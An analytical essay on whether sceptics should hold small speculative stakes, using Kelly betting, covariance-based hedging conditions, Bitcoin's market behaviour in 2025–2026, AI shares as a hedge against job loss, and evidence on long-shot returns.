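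In 2002, Karl Diether, Christopher Malloy and Anna Scherbina tested this prediction on American shares, using the spread of analysts' profit forecasts as a measure of disagreement. The fifth of shares with the most disagreement returned about 9.5 percentage points a year less than the fifth with the least. The difference was largest among small companies, whose shares tend to be harder to borrow.

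Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia gave the main theoretical reply in 1987. If traders know that pessimists can't sell, they will allow for the missing bad news and offer less, so the price will be right on average, though it may respond more slowly when something goes wrong. Careful traders should behave this way, but the returns that Diether and his colleagues found suggest that many buyers don't.

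Miller's argument does not support holding a little "in case". If the price is too high because doubters are missing from the market, a doubter should trust his own estimate more and own less.

The argument also has less force for Bitcoin than for most speculative assets, because betting against Bitcoin is easy. On the day that crypto recovered a little, three exchanges closed $478.5 million of borrowed bets whose owners had run out of collateral. EconoTimes reports that $298.2 million of those were bets on a fall, so pessimists were evidently in the market. But they lost that money in a single day, when Bitcoin rose 12% and was still far below its price of a week before. Someone convinced that Bitcoin will eventually be worthless may sensibly decline to bet against it, so some pessimism probably still stays out of the price. Newly launched tokens are much closer to Miller's case, since there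 is often no practical way to bet against them.

Prices can also err in the other direction. Berkowitz writes that many crypto investors trade with borrowed money, and that more than 500,000 of them had faced forced sales by early on 5 December. The evening before, Bitcoin had fallen by about 10% in half an hour. A price that moves like this is poor evidence of what people believe about the next ten years. Dodard and Le have a similar worry about calmer times, because Bitcoin has no income to anchor its value and its price closely follows the money flowing in and out of funds. They suggest 1% to 1.5% in crypto for investors who already regard it as part of the market, but advise everyone else to avoid it or treat it as an occasional opportunity.

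Confidence also distorts a price. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that when people stake different fractions of the Kelly amount, the price weights each person's belief by that fraction as well as by wealth. For example, if two traders are equally rich, a cautious one might put the chance at 2% and stake a quarter of the Kelly amount, while a confident one puts it at 20% and stakes all of it. Their average belief is 11%, but the price is 16.4%. Giving the confident trader more weight would improve the price only if confident people were usually right.

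Such mistakes don't always disappear as bad forecasters lose their money. Kets, Pennock and colleagues found in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* that prices can be more accurate when the bad forecasters survive. In one of their simulations, two traders bet against each other 100,000 times on an event with a 60% chance. One always believes the chance is 30%, and the other always believes it is 80%. If both stake the full Kelly amount, the second trader, who is less wrong, ends up with all the money, and the price settles at 80%. If both stake a hundredth of that amount, the first ends up with about 40% of the money and the second with about 60%, and the price averages 60%.

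Whenever the price is above 60%, the trader who believes 30% gains money on average, which lets him pull the price down. Whenever it is below 60%, the other trader gains and pulls it up. Very risk-averse traders, who also bet little, produced the same result. With large bets, fortunes swing so much that one trader is eventually ruined, and nobody is left to correct the other. Kets and colleagues proved only part of this and support the rest with simulations.

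Their finding supports trusting prices in markets where most people, like ordinary investors, put a small share of their wealth into any one asset. It may not fully apply to an asset like Bitcoin, because its long-run fate is a single event and mistakes cannot even out over repeated rounds. The finding also requires the truth to lie between the beliefs of the most pessimistic and most optimistic traders. If everybody in the market is too hopeful, the price settles at the belief of the least hopeful trader, which is still too high. This is likely for a token that nobody can sell short, because the people who would have pulled its price down never entered the market.

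## When a small stake is a hedge

An investor who expects to lose money on an asset, even after taking the market price into account, may still have a good reason to hold some of it if it tends to pay when the rest of his wealth or income does badly. Cuban used to see Bitcoin as a hedge. Fortune (2026) reported in May that he had "always thought it was a better version of gold than gold" and the best alternative to a currency that was losing its value.

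### A ticket that pays at the right time

Suppose the buyer who puts the ticket's chance at 4% has wealth of 100, and the ticket is a claim on a start-up. If the start-up succeeds, it will put his employer out of business and halve his wealth. With logarithmic utility, an extra unit of money is worth twice as much to him when he has 50 as when he has 100. The 4% chance of gaining 19 therefore counts as 0.04 × 19 × 2 = 1.52, and the 96% chance of losing 1 counts as 0.96. He should buy, even though the ticket loses 0.2 on average.

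His best stake is about 1.5 tickets. It costs him 0.3 on average and leaves him with 78 instead of 50 if the start-up succeeds. His break-even chance has dropped from 5% to about 2.6%.

A ticket is worth less to its holder if it pays off when he is already richer. If the start-up's success would make him 50% richer because he owns shares in its suppliers, his break-even chance rises to about 7.3%. If he puts the chance of success at 6%, he should turn the ticket down, even though it makes money on average.

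A small stake in an asset the investor doubts is a hedge only if being wrong about the asset would make him poorer. Usually it wouldn't. If the ticket pays and the 4% buyer has none, he still has his 100 and has only missed a gain. He may want to buy it to avoid regret, but he doesn't need it to protect his wealth. As far as Cuban's posts show, a crypto recovery would not hurt the rest of his fortune, so his coins don't hedge against his pessimism being wrong. The same coins might be a hedge for the owner of a money-transfer business that crypto could replace.

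People also call a holding a hedge because they can lose only what they put in. That limit makes a bad result bearable, but it doesn't affect when the holding pays, and every lottery ticket limits losses in the same way. Diversification, which is different again, means spreading money over assets that don't rise and fall together, so that their swings partly cancel. A woman with a hundred unrelated tickets is well diversified, but if each has a 4% chance of paying, diversifying only makes her average loss of 20 more predictable.

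### The condition for an investor with other assets

Arrow's result assumes that the investor has no other risky assets. Most investors have some, and for them the test is stricter or looser depending on how the new asset moves with the ones they already hold.

Suppose an investor values a portfolio at its expected excess return minus half of γ times its variance, where γ is her relative risk aversion. (Merton's formula follows from the same rule when there is only one risky asset.) She moves a small share of her wealth, *f*, from cash into a new asset. Her expected return rises by *f* times the asset's expected excess return. Her variance rises by about 2*f* times the *covariance* of the asset with her portfolio, which is their correlation multiplied by both volatilities. (Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly returns.) The move therefore helps her only if

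expected excess return > γ × covariance with the portfolio.

Suppose an investor has a γ of 3 and a portfolio with a volatility of 12%, and is considering a coin with a volatility of 60%. At a correlation of 0.4, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.12 × 0.6, or 0.0288, so she needs an expected excess return of about 8.6% a year to buy the first unit. Once she holds some of the coin, its own variance counts too. With 1% in the coin and 99% in her original portfolio, the covariance is 0.99 × 0.0288 + 0.01 × 0.36, or 0.0321, and the return she needs rises to about 9.6%.

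| Correlation with the rest of the portfolio | Return needed for the first unit | For a 1% holding | For a 5% holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17.3% | 18.2% | 21.8% |
| 0.4 | 8.6% | 9.6% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 0% | 1.1% | 5.4% |
| −0.1 | −2.2% | −1.1% | 3.3% |

At a correlation of zero, Arrow's condition applies again. At minus 0.1, the first unit is worth holding even if she expects it to lose up to 2.2% a year. If she expects a loss of 1% a year at that correlation, her best holding is about 1% of her wealth. Under this rule, only a negative correlation can justify holding an asset she expects to lose money on, however small the stake.

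Diversification alone can't justify the stake. At a correlation of 0.1, moving 1% of her portfolio into the coin lowers the portfolio's volatility from 12% to 11.96%, while moving the same 1% into cash lowers it to 11.88%. Advocates of small crypto holdings sometimes present the first reduction as a benefit in itself, but the coin still has to earn about 2.2% more than cash before the first unit is worth having.

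The figures in the bottom row are hard to use because nobody can measure a correlation that precisely. Ten years of monthly returns leave a standard error of about 0.09, so an investor who finds a correlation of −0.1 can't tell it from zero. She should also have a reason to expect the asset to pay in bad times. Variance is also a poor measure of rare disasters, and the method used for the start-up ticket handles them better.

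### Bitcoin in bad weeks for shares

Bitcoin's recent correlation with shares is clearly positive. Daodu (2026), in *Bitcoin's Correlation With the S&P 500 Just Hit 0.80*, reports figures from the data firm Glassnode on daily moves when US markets were open. The correlation was about 0.45 from the end of March 2025 to 6 November 2026, and 0.80 over the last 30 of those sessions. For an investor whose portfolio moves like the S&P 500, with the volatilities above, a 1% holding needs an expected excess return of about 10.7% a year at a correlation of 0.45 and about 18% at 0.80.

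Chance alone would rarely turn a correlation of 0.45 into 0.80 over thirty sessions, so the relationship between bitcoin and shares probably changes. The two also moved closely together in 2022, when rising interest rates hurt both, until the crypto exchange FTX collapsed that November and only crypto suffered. Someone who plans to hold for years should give more weight to the long-run correlation, though even 0.45 makes bitcoin a poor hedge.

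A correlation also treats rises and falls alike, which makes Bitcoin look like a better hedge than it has been. Daodu notes that it has been falling harder than shares and missing their rebounds, and that it closed at a 30-day low while the technology-heavy NASDAQ gained 1.1%. At the end of November, Bitcoin again fell with technology shares and then missed their recovery, according to *Wall Street Bounces, Bitcoin Doesn't* (2026).

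Larger sell-offs are a fairer test, because that is when a hedge should pay off. Bitwise, a company that sells crypto funds, looked at the four falls of more than 10% in US shares from 2018 to 2025. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Fell More Than U.S. Stocks in Four Selloffs, Bitwise Finds* (2026) reports that Bitcoin fell further than shares in all four. Gold rose in two of them and lost less than shares in the other two. Four episodes are a small sample, but Bitwise had no commercial reason to make Bitcoin look worse than gold. It also noted that Bitcoin gained the most in the year after the 2018 low, which helps a patient holder but not someone who needed the money during the fall.

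The sell-off of early December 2026 was different because it began in crypto. The evening before, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple and other technology companies had backed the official encryption warning with a statement about the risk from quantum computers (Grigera Naón, *Bitcoin tumbles to $51,000 after Anthropic and tech giants back NSA call*, 2026). On 3 December Bitcoin fell 13.66%, its worst day since FTX, while the S&P 500 ended little changed (EconoTimes, *Bitcoin Falls 13.66% as U.S. Stocks Diverge Before Payrolls Report*, 2026). By 4 December it had fallen to $50,330, down 15% in 48 hours (BNN Bloomberg, *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000*, 2026).

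When Bitcoin crashes and the other asset stands still, the measured correlation falls, but only because Bitcoin's own volatility has gone up. This doesn't make Bitcoin a better diversifier. The covariance hardly changes, so the return needed to justify the first unit of Bitcoin stays about the same, and the return needed to justify a 1% holding rises.

The cause of the fall also suggests that Bitcoin would be a bad thing to own if attackers could break today's encryption. Companies of every kind rely on encryption, so this "isn't just a cryptocurrency issue", said Patrick O'Hare, an analyst at Briefing.com, according to BNN Bloomberg. Bitcoin might collapse at the same time as banks and other businesses lost money. Assets that investors expected to gain from the danger rose that week. Cybersecurity shares went up, and Zcash, a cryptocurrency whose makers say they are developing protection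 against quantum computers, rose by around 30% in a day. A worried Bitcoin owner could hedge with those, though the protection costs more after such a jump.

JPMorgan made a more careful claim for Bitcoin in February 2021, telling clients that they could put up to 1% of a portfolio in cryptocurrencies to improve its return for the risk taken. Morris (2021), in *JPMorgan*, noted that Bitcoin had not been trading like a hedge against inflation and that the bank recommended it as a diversifier. That advice depends on the expected return, as the table shows. At a correlation of 0.45, a 1% holding had to be expected to beat cash by more than 10% a year to improve the portfolio's return for its risk. Bitcoin cost $49,902 on the day of the article, and someone who bought then and held until 4 December 2026 had gained less than 1% in almost six years. One result can't prove the advice wrong, and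 a holder who sold some near the $126,000 peak did much better.

A defender of Bitcoin could object that shares are the wrong comparison, because Bitcoin is meant to protect people whose currency collapses or whose government freezes their bank accounts. Such events are rare in ordinary market years, so a correlation with shares can't show whether Bitcoin would protect people from them. The argument is reasonable for someone whose savings are all in deposits in a weak currency. It is weaker for a rich American who owns shares and property, much of which would keep its value if the dollar fell. In either case, Bitcoin is useful as a hedge only if it holds its value in the crisis, and Cuban thought it had failed to do so during the Iran war.

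### AI shares and the people AI may replace

AI shares are a better candidate for a hedge, at least for people whose pay AI may reduce. If AI proves less useful than its enthusiasts expect, a worker in that position loses money on the shares but keeps her job. If it proves more useful, she may lose her job, but the shares may rise sharply. A worker who doubts AI may therefore have a reason to own some of the shares, because she could lose her salary if she is wrong.

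Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, models this in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). Several AI models wrote the theory, prose and literature review of the first draft, from April 2025, as part of his *Prompts-to-Paper* project, and AI agents wrote the body of the 2026 version. Chen says in his preface that one of its results, about households blocking AI development, is wrong as stated. The results on share prices don't depend on it.

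Each year the economy in the model has a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. Total consumption then rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so its own spending falls by 25%. AI companies' dividends more than triple, raising their share of all dividends from 15% to 32%, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%. The idea comes from a 2012 model by Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas, in which growth shares protect investors against new firms that displace the old.

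The covariance condition gives the value of this protection. Suppose AI shares have a volatility of 30% and a correlation of 0.8 with the rest of a worker's portfolio. Their covariance with it is then the same as the coin's at a correlation of 0.4, so in ordinary times she needs an excess return of 8.6% a year to hold the first unit. Suppose there is also a 1% yearly chance that AI cuts her spending by a quarter while AI shares rise by 220%, in line with their dividends in the model. With a γ of 3, money is worth 1/0.75³, or 2.4 times as much to her after the cut. Multiplying the extra 1.4 by the 1% chance and the 220% gain gives about 3% a year, which lowers the excess return she needs to 5.6%.

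If AI halved her spending, money would be worth eight times as much to her, and the same calculation gives about 15%. She could then hold a small position even if she expected it to lose up to 6.8% a year. The investor who was 80% sure that AI shares were overpriced expected to lose 2.8% a year on them, so he should hold some if AI would halve his spending but none if it would cut his spending by a quarter.

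The table repeats the calculation for other outcomes, still with a 1% yearly chance that AI cuts her spending.

| What AI shares do when AI cuts her spending | Excess return needed if spending falls 25% | If spending falls 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rise 220% | 5.6% | −6.8% |
| Rise 110% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| Rise 20% | 8.4% | 7.2% |
| Fall 50% | 9.3% | 12.1% |

The lower rows matter because the gains may go to companies whose shares she can't buy. Founders and early investors hold much of the relevant equity, and some of the firms that replace her may not exist yet. This is why listed AI shares are only a partial hedge in Chen's model. In reality they could be a worse hedge, because an unlisted company that built the system that took her job might also ruin the listed AI companies she had invested in.

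Taxes could also weaken the hedge or reduce the need for it. If the government took half the gain on her shares and gave her nothing, she would be in the second row of the table. If it used the tax to support people who had lost work, she would need less protection. In Chen's example, the household starts with 70% of all consumption, and after the singularity the government taxes AI owners' consumption and gives the household the proceeds, minus some waste. By the paper's formula, a tax of about 20%, with a tenth of the proceeds wasted, would be enough to leave the household no poorer than before, so it would have no loss to hedge with AI shares. If the singularity were much larger and raised output tenfold, a 30% tax would multiply the household's spending by 3.5 even if the government wasted over a quarter of the money. Nobody knows whether a government would do this, so a worker can't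 count on it, but the possibility is a reason to think the worst cases in the table are less likely than they seem.

Other investors may have had the same idea, in which case the price already includes the protection. In the model, with a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. At half that chance, the ratios are about 15.5 and 11. The ratios at the 1% chance imply that AI shares return about 5.8% in a year without a singularity, and other shares about 9.7%. The household pays the difference for its insurance. If there is a 20% chance that the singularity kills everyone, the price-to-dividend ratio of AI shares is 1.7 times that of other shares instead of twice, because the winnings are worthless if everyone dies.

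Chen suggests that this explains part of the high price of AI shares today. It might, but prices would also be high if buyers expected large profits, and the model can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations. The hedge can still be useful when its price is fair for the average household, because that price is low for someone whose pay is more exposed to AI than most people's, though high for a retired person with no pay to lose.

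The people who would gain most from this hedge may be the least able to afford it. Jonny Jonson, a wealth adviser, told Fortune (2026) in April that AI could be "incredibly dangerous" for younger workers because it threatened their jobs, but "actually great" for older investors if it kept shares rising. Suppose a worker earns 60,000 a year and has saved 50,000. If AI halved her pay for five years, she would lose 150,000. If she held 5% of her savings in AI shares and they rose by 220%, she would gain 5,500, or about five weeks' pay. To cover the whole loss she would need about 68,000 in AI shares, which is more than she has. A small stake would therefore hedge only a small part of her risk, and a large one would expose her to a crash in AI shares. For someone who works for an AI company, owning its shares adds to the risk, because he could lose his job and his savings together if the company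 failed.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a purer hedge on his blog, Overcoming Bias. The hedge starts with a precise definition of the event workers fear, such as labour-force participation falling from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. A dealer then splits a broad fund of shares, bonds and property into two claims. One pays out the fund if the event happens by a set date, and the other pays out if it doesn't. The two together are always worth one fund, so the dealer takes no risk. Workers buy the first claim, and investors who aren't worried buy the second.

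If buyers and sellers put the chance at 10%, the first claim on a fund worth 100 would cost about 10, though strong demand from workers could push the price higher. A worker who wanted to gain 150,000 would need to spend about 17,000, provided that the fund kept its value, and it wouldn't matter which company had taken her job. Like the ticket, the claim pays only when she most needs it, but it pays 10 times its price instead of 20. It pays nothing if AI replaces workers slowly or replaces only those in her occupation.

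## Small chances of very large gains

The ticket pays 20 times its price, but some assets seem to offer thousands of times theirs. If the payoff is 5,000 times the stake, a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting it is enough to break even on average, and most people who doubt an asset would admit at least that much chance that they are wrong. People were recommending Bitcoin on these grounds when it cost less than a dollar. Those who followed their own advice made a great deal of money, but that doesn't settle whether their reasoning was good.

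### Bitcoin at 90 cents

In February 2011, users of the LessWrong forum discussed whether Bitcoin was a way to make money. Gwern Branwen, a writer and a regular there, put the chance that it would replace a fair-sized national currency at between 0 and 0.1%, and thought a coin would then be worth $10,000 or more. To be cautious, he assumed a 0.05% chance of $5,000 and concluded that a coin was worth $25 to him. The correct result was $2.50, which was still more than the price of about 91 cents.

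One of the others was Wei Dai. The Bitcoin white paper cites his 1998 design for a digital currency, according to Bitcoin Archive's *Wei Dai clarifies his connection to Bitcoin and begins mining* (2011). Dai answered that anyone who valued a coin at $25 should simply buy some. Branwen, who meant to produce coins on his laptop, replied that he didn't trust his analysis enough to spend more than electricity and time on it, and that he had very little money anyway.

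His caution was about right. On his corrected figures, the Kelly stake was 0.03% of wealth, or $3 for somebody with savings of $10,000.

The blogger Mencius Moldbug, whom Branwen quoted in the thread, made the argument in a purer form. If Bitcoin became the world's money, its 21 million coins would be worth about $100 trillion in total, or $4.8 million each. Even if the chance of that were one in a million, a coin would have an expected value of $4.80, about five times its price. He thought the real chance was higher, and advised readers to buy a few coins but no more than ten. But at one in a million, an investor with logarithmic utility would need about $1.1 million before buying a single coin, so the bet wouldn't suit most people. For such an investor with $100,000 to spend $9 on ten coins, the chance had to be about 1 in 11,000.

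Seven years later, ten coins were worth $116,000. In *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy*, Scott Alexander (2018) asked how well the forum's users had done on what he called the easiest possible test of their judgement. In a survey of his blog's readers, 9% said they had made at least $1,000 from crypto by December 2017. Among those who had come from LessWrong, 15% said they had made that much and 3% over $100,000. He gave the community a C and himself an F. He had agreed with the case for Bitcoin and looked up how to buy it, but gave up because it seemed like a lot of work. In 2016 he told his father to buy Ethereum, and his father's money grew a hundredfold, but Alexander bought none.

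The survey is weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning. It counted people who made money but not what others lost. One commenter had bought ten coins for about $10 each in 2012 and lost them all when the exchange Mt. Gox collapsed. Another pointed out that Alexander had no comparison group, such as people in the technology industry who had never read LessWrong.

Alexander later accepted that the price of the coins was the smaller part of the cost. A commenter who had made about $500,000 said it had taken him five hours to learn how to buy them. Branwen valued his own time at $10 an hour, and at that rate five hours of learning raised the cost of ten coins from $10 to about $60. To break even, the buyer then needed a 1 in 1,900 chance of the coins reaching $116,000, instead of 1 in 11,600. If the buyer also had an even chance of losing the coins to thieves or selling them early, the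 chance had to be about 1 in 970.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, thought there was nothing to regret. He suspected that Alexander, in hindsight, was overlooking the many points where events or choices could have gone differently. To get the full gain, a person had to buy at $1, hold at $10 and $100, sell at $800 just before Mt. Gox failed, and then move the money into Ethereum. Yudkowsky asked what habit of thought would have led people to buy Bitcoin without leading them into many other mistakes. Someone willing to bet on tiny chances of 5,000-fold gains, he thought, would already have lost money on three or four other such bets and dismissed Bitcoin when it came along.

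This argument is too quick with the arithmetic. Four failures at 0.1% of wealth each cost 0.4% in total, while one 5,000-fold success at the same stake multiplies wealth by about six. The habit is profitable as long as more than 1 in 5,000 of the promises comes true. The former options trader Nassim Taleb (2021), in *Bitcoin, Currencies, and Fragility*, estimated that there were about 10,000 cryptocurrencies, so two such successes among them would have been enough to break even. Bitcoin and Ethereum may both qualify, for someone who bought at the very beginning and held.

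Yudkowsky's objection is stronger as a point about sellers. Anybody can launch a token in an afternoon. If many people began buying anything that promised a 5,000-fold gain, sellers would soon make far more than 5,000 false promises for each one that came true. The rule could have worked in 2011 partly because hardly anyone followed it.

He also argued that professional investors badly want money and had mostly stayed out too, so an amateur had no reason to expect to do better. Alexei Andreev, another LessWrong user, replied that Bitcoin was then obscure and that judging it took knowledge of both economics and cryptography, which few professionals had. That was a fair description of 2011, but it doesn't help a buyer today, because large funds now have opinions on Bitcoin.

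The payoff has shrunk as well. If Bitcoin replaced all $221 trillion of the investable assets that State Street counts, a coin would be worth about 210 times its early-December price of roughly $50,000. If it only matched the value of gold, the gain would be about 13-fold, and the buyer would need a chance of nearly 8% to break even. Bitcoin would then be an ordinary speculative bet, like the ticket.

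With bets of that size, buying everything that might succeed loses a lot of money on average. Suppose an investor stakes 1% of her wealth on each of forty tickets, and each has an independent 2% chance of paying 20 times the stake. There is a 55% chance that at least one pays, but she spends 40% of her wealth and gets back 16% on average, an expected loss of 24% of her wealth.

| Winning tickets out of forty | Chance | Change in her wealth |
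|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | −40% |
| One | 36% | −20% |
| Two | 14% | no change |
| Three or more | 5% | +20% or more |

If she feels vindicated, it will most likely be because she won exactly once. She can then tell people about the twentyfold gain, though she has lost a fifth of her money overall. Alexander wrote of such arguments that "you only need one of them to be right" to come out ahead. That is true of a 5,000-fold gain, which pays for thousands of failures, but a twentyfold gain pays for only twenty.

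### A trillion dollars at one in a thousand

Marks (2025), in *Is It a Bubble?*, describes the same reasoning among investors in AI. His example is Etched, a start-up that raised $120 million to build a chip to compete with Nvidia's. Its chief executive said the company would die if transformers, the design behind today's language models, went out of use, and would otherwise become the biggest company of all time. Marks supposes that success would make Etched worth only $1 trillion, a fifth of Nvidia's peak. A 0.1% chance of reaching that value would be worth $1 billion, over eight times the investment if $120 million bought the whole company. "Who's to say Etched doesn't have that chance?" he asks. He calls this "lottery-ticket thinking".

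Marks accepts the method, which venture capitalists use every day, but objects that people stop checking the other assumptions once they are thinking about a trillion dollars. In his example, if later fundraising leaves the investors with a quarter of the company, the expected return falls from 8.3 times the stake to 2.1. If success also takes ten years, that is about 7.6% a year. If the chance of success is also 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the expected return is 1.04 times the stake after ten years, much less than a safe asset paying 4% a year would return. Even on the original figures, the Kelly stake is only 0.09% of the investor's wealth.

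Nobody can check whether the chance is 0.1% or 0.05%. To rule out a 0.1% chance with 95% confidence, an investor would have to watch about 3,000 comparable companies fail. Smaller chances are impossible to check. *Bitcoin and Beyond* (2013) valued a coin at 50 euros by giving Bitcoin a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming half the world's money, which would make each coin worth 5 million euros. At 1 in a million, the coin would have been worth 5 euros. There have never been 100,000 currencies, so an investor can't use history to choose between the two figures.

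An investor's errors don't cancel out, even if she overestimates some chances and underestimates others, because she buys only the assets that look good. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. In their illustration, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, a person compares three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased and has a standard deviation of 1, yet the highest of the three averages 0.85. Whoever picks the best-looking option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) after finding an error in some of their simulations.

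Long shots are hard to choose well because most are worth about equally little and good ones are rare. Suppose 1,000 tickets are on sale at 1 each, and every winning ticket pays 20. Twenty have a 10% chance of winning and 980 have a 1% chance. An investor who classifies tickets correctly nine times in ten will buy 18 of the good ones and 98 of the bad ones. These 116 tickets have an average chance of 2.4%, so she loses about half her money on average, even though she judges most tickets correctly. To break even, she could mistake no more than 22 of the 980 bad tickets for good ones.

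Smith and Winkler recommend moving every estimate towards what one would expect of such options in general before choosing. In this example, one would treat a ticket that appears to have a 10% chance as having a 2.4% chance, and would not buy it.

### What long shots have paid

Several markets offer evidence on how long shots do. Prediction markets are the closest to the ticket. Their contracts pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a 5-cent contract is exactly like the ticket. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades on Polymarket from November 2022 to March 2026 and calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it to the end. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, did something similar for over 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, a rival market.

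Turan Bali, Nusret Cakici and Robert Whitelaw (2011) sorted American shares each month by their largest one-day gain in the month before, which they used as a measure of how much a share was like a lottery ticket. They compared what the top and bottom tenths earned next. Bradrania and Gao (2026), in *Trust and Lottery-Related Anomalies*, did the same for Nasdaq companies from 1996 to 2018, separating regions where people tend to say that most others can be trusted from regions where fewer do.

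Hendrik Bessembinder measured how much each American share had earned over its whole life. In *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?* (2018), he found that most shares since 1926 had earned less than short-term government debt, and that the best-performing 4% of companies accounted for the market's entire net gain. He extended the data to 2025 in *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (2026).

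| What investors bought | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket contracts under 10 cents | Lost 19.3% of the money spent | Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe |
| Kalshi contracts under 10 cents | Lost over 60% | Bürgi and colleagues |
| Shares with the biggest recent one-day gains | Earned over 1% a month less than those with the smallest | Bali, Cakici and Whitelaw |
| The same on Nasdaq, in high-trust regions | Earned 1.34% a month less | Bradrania and Gao |
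| Every US share, 1926–2025, held while it was listed | Mean gain of 30,621%, median loss of 6.9% | Bessembinder |

If buyers of 5-cent contracts lose the same share of their stake as the average buyer of cheap contracts, those contracts pay out about 4% of the time on Polymarket and at most 2% on Kalshi. The man's 4% estimate for his ticket would have been right for a typical Polymarket long shot, while the forty bad tickets resemble Kalshi's.

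The margin of error on the Polymarket figure includes zero, and the result depends on how contracts are weighted. Polymarket groups related contracts under one event, such as all the candidates in an election. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave each event equal weight, long shots gained 4.1%. The losses were concentrated in events with many separate contracts and in events that attracted the most money, while cheap contracts on sport made a profit. So a sceptic has more reason to avoid popular long shots than long shots in general. People who kept buying long shots did no better or worse than other buyers, so practice doesn't seem to help.

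The results for shares apply less directly to an asset that might rise a thousandfold, because a large one-day gain last month is a crude sign of that potential. Bradrania and Gao think buyers overpay because they believe optimistic stories that are hard to verify. Their explanation fits the gap in low-trust regions, which was 0.87% a month and too small to tell from chance. But after allowing for other differences between companies, the effect of trust was only about 2% a year. The evidence for crypto is contradictory. *MAX momentum in cryptocurrency markets*, by Li, Urquhart and colleagues, found that coins with the largest one-day gains went on to earn more than the others, while *Speculation and lottery-like demand in cryptocurrency markets* reports that they earned less, by over 1.5% a week.

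Bessembinder's figures seem to support holding a little of everything, however doubtful. Of 29,081 companies, 46 created half of the $91 trillion that shareholders gained beyond the return on government debt. Only 41% of shares beat that debt, according to Morningstar's *Why Most Stocks Aren’t Worth Owning* (2026). The gains are also becoming more concentrated. From 2017 to 2025, thirteen companies created half of the gain, and a sceptic who left out only Nvidia missed 9% of it.

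But a sceptic can't know in advance which shares those will be. Morrow (2026), in *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market*, quotes Bessembinder's warning that there is a "big distinction" between identifying the winners looking back and looking forward. The median result for a single share picked at random is a loss of 6.9%, so "it might be the next Nvidia" is a poor reason to buy one. Those 46 companies created nearly $1 trillion each on average, though several created much less. They are 0.16% of the companies that reached the stock market, and most start-ups never reach it, so Marks's 0.1% for a new chip company is generous.

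Many of the biggest winners also made their gains at moderate rates over many decades. The thirty shares with the largest total gains since 1926 had a median return of only 13% a year and had been on the market for 94 years on average. Altria, the tobacco company that ranks first, returned 16.5% a year, which turned $1 into $4.4 million over the century. Nvidia was perhaps more like a lottery ticket, since its value rose about 8,000-fold between 1999 and its peak, as Marks notes.

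The returns on exciting shares are a reason not to hold more than the market weight of an asset just because it might soar. Bessembinder's results are a reason not to hold far less than the market weight in a large part of the market, such as all AI companies, which may include several of the next winners. Leaving out one doubtful share with a market weight of 0.1% makes little difference unless it turns out to be a winner like the 46.

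### Taleb's argument that Bitcoin is worth nothing

Everything so far assumes that a long shot has some value, but Taleb argues that Bitcoin has none. A share is a claim on future profits, and gold is used in jewellery and industry, but Bitcoin pays its owner nothing, so its value depends entirely on what somebody will pay for it later. It also needs computers to keep maintaining its ledger. He says that if there is any chance each year, however tiny, that interest fades and Bitcoin becomes worthless for good, its present value must be exactly zero.

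Suppose a safe asset pays 4% a year and Bitcoin has a 2% chance each year of failing for good. To match the safe asset on average, a buyer needs Bitcoin's price to rise about 6% in a year if it survives (1.04/0.98 ≈ 1.06). Every later buyer needs the same. If other investable assets grow at 4% a year, Bitcoin, now about 0.4% of the total, would have to be worth more than all of them combined within about 270 years. Since that can't happen, some future buyer will refuse to pay. The buyer before him, foreseeing this, will refuse too, and so on back to today's buyer.

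Taleb's argument does show that scarcity alone can't make an asset without income a good investment at every price. But a refusal to buy in the distant future leads people to refuse today only if every buyer expects all later buyers to reason this way, and people plainly buy things to resell without looking 270 years ahead. Taleb's conclusion also requires the income to be exactly zero. He exempts collectibles, because their owners enjoy looking at them, and would exempt Bitcoin had it become a working currency. But someone who uses Bitcoin to get savings out of a country with a collapsing currency also gets a service from it, which works like a dividend.

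On the same figures, an asset whose price stays level is worth its yearly services divided by 6%. To justify Bitcoin's value of about $0.94 trillion, its services would have to be worth about $56 billion a year. If they are worth a tenth of that, Bitcoin is worth a tenth of its price. A sceptic may well believe this, and it is a strong case that Bitcoin is overpriced, but not that it is worthless.

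Taleb once admired Bitcoin, as CoinDesk's *Nassim Taleb, Erstwhile Bitcoin Admirer, Publishes Paper Trashing It* notes. He wrote a foreword for a book by the economist Saifedean Ammous in which he praised Bitcoin for being owned by its users. His change of mind doesn't count against the paper's argument, but it is a reason not to be fully confident in either of his views. Someone 90% persuaded by the paper still has to ask what Bitcoin would be worth if the paper were wrong.

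### Pascal's mugging

A person who accepts every bet with a high enough expected value can lose everything to a stranger who promises a large enough reward. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version of the story, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more money the next day. Pascal thinks the chance that he will is tiny. The mugger raises the promise until the tiny chance multiplied by the reward exceeds the value of the wallet, and Pascal hands it over. Yudkowsky invented the problem in 2007 and called it *Pascal's mugging*. In his reply to Alexander, he remarked that Bitcoin was a real Pascal's mugging that paid out.

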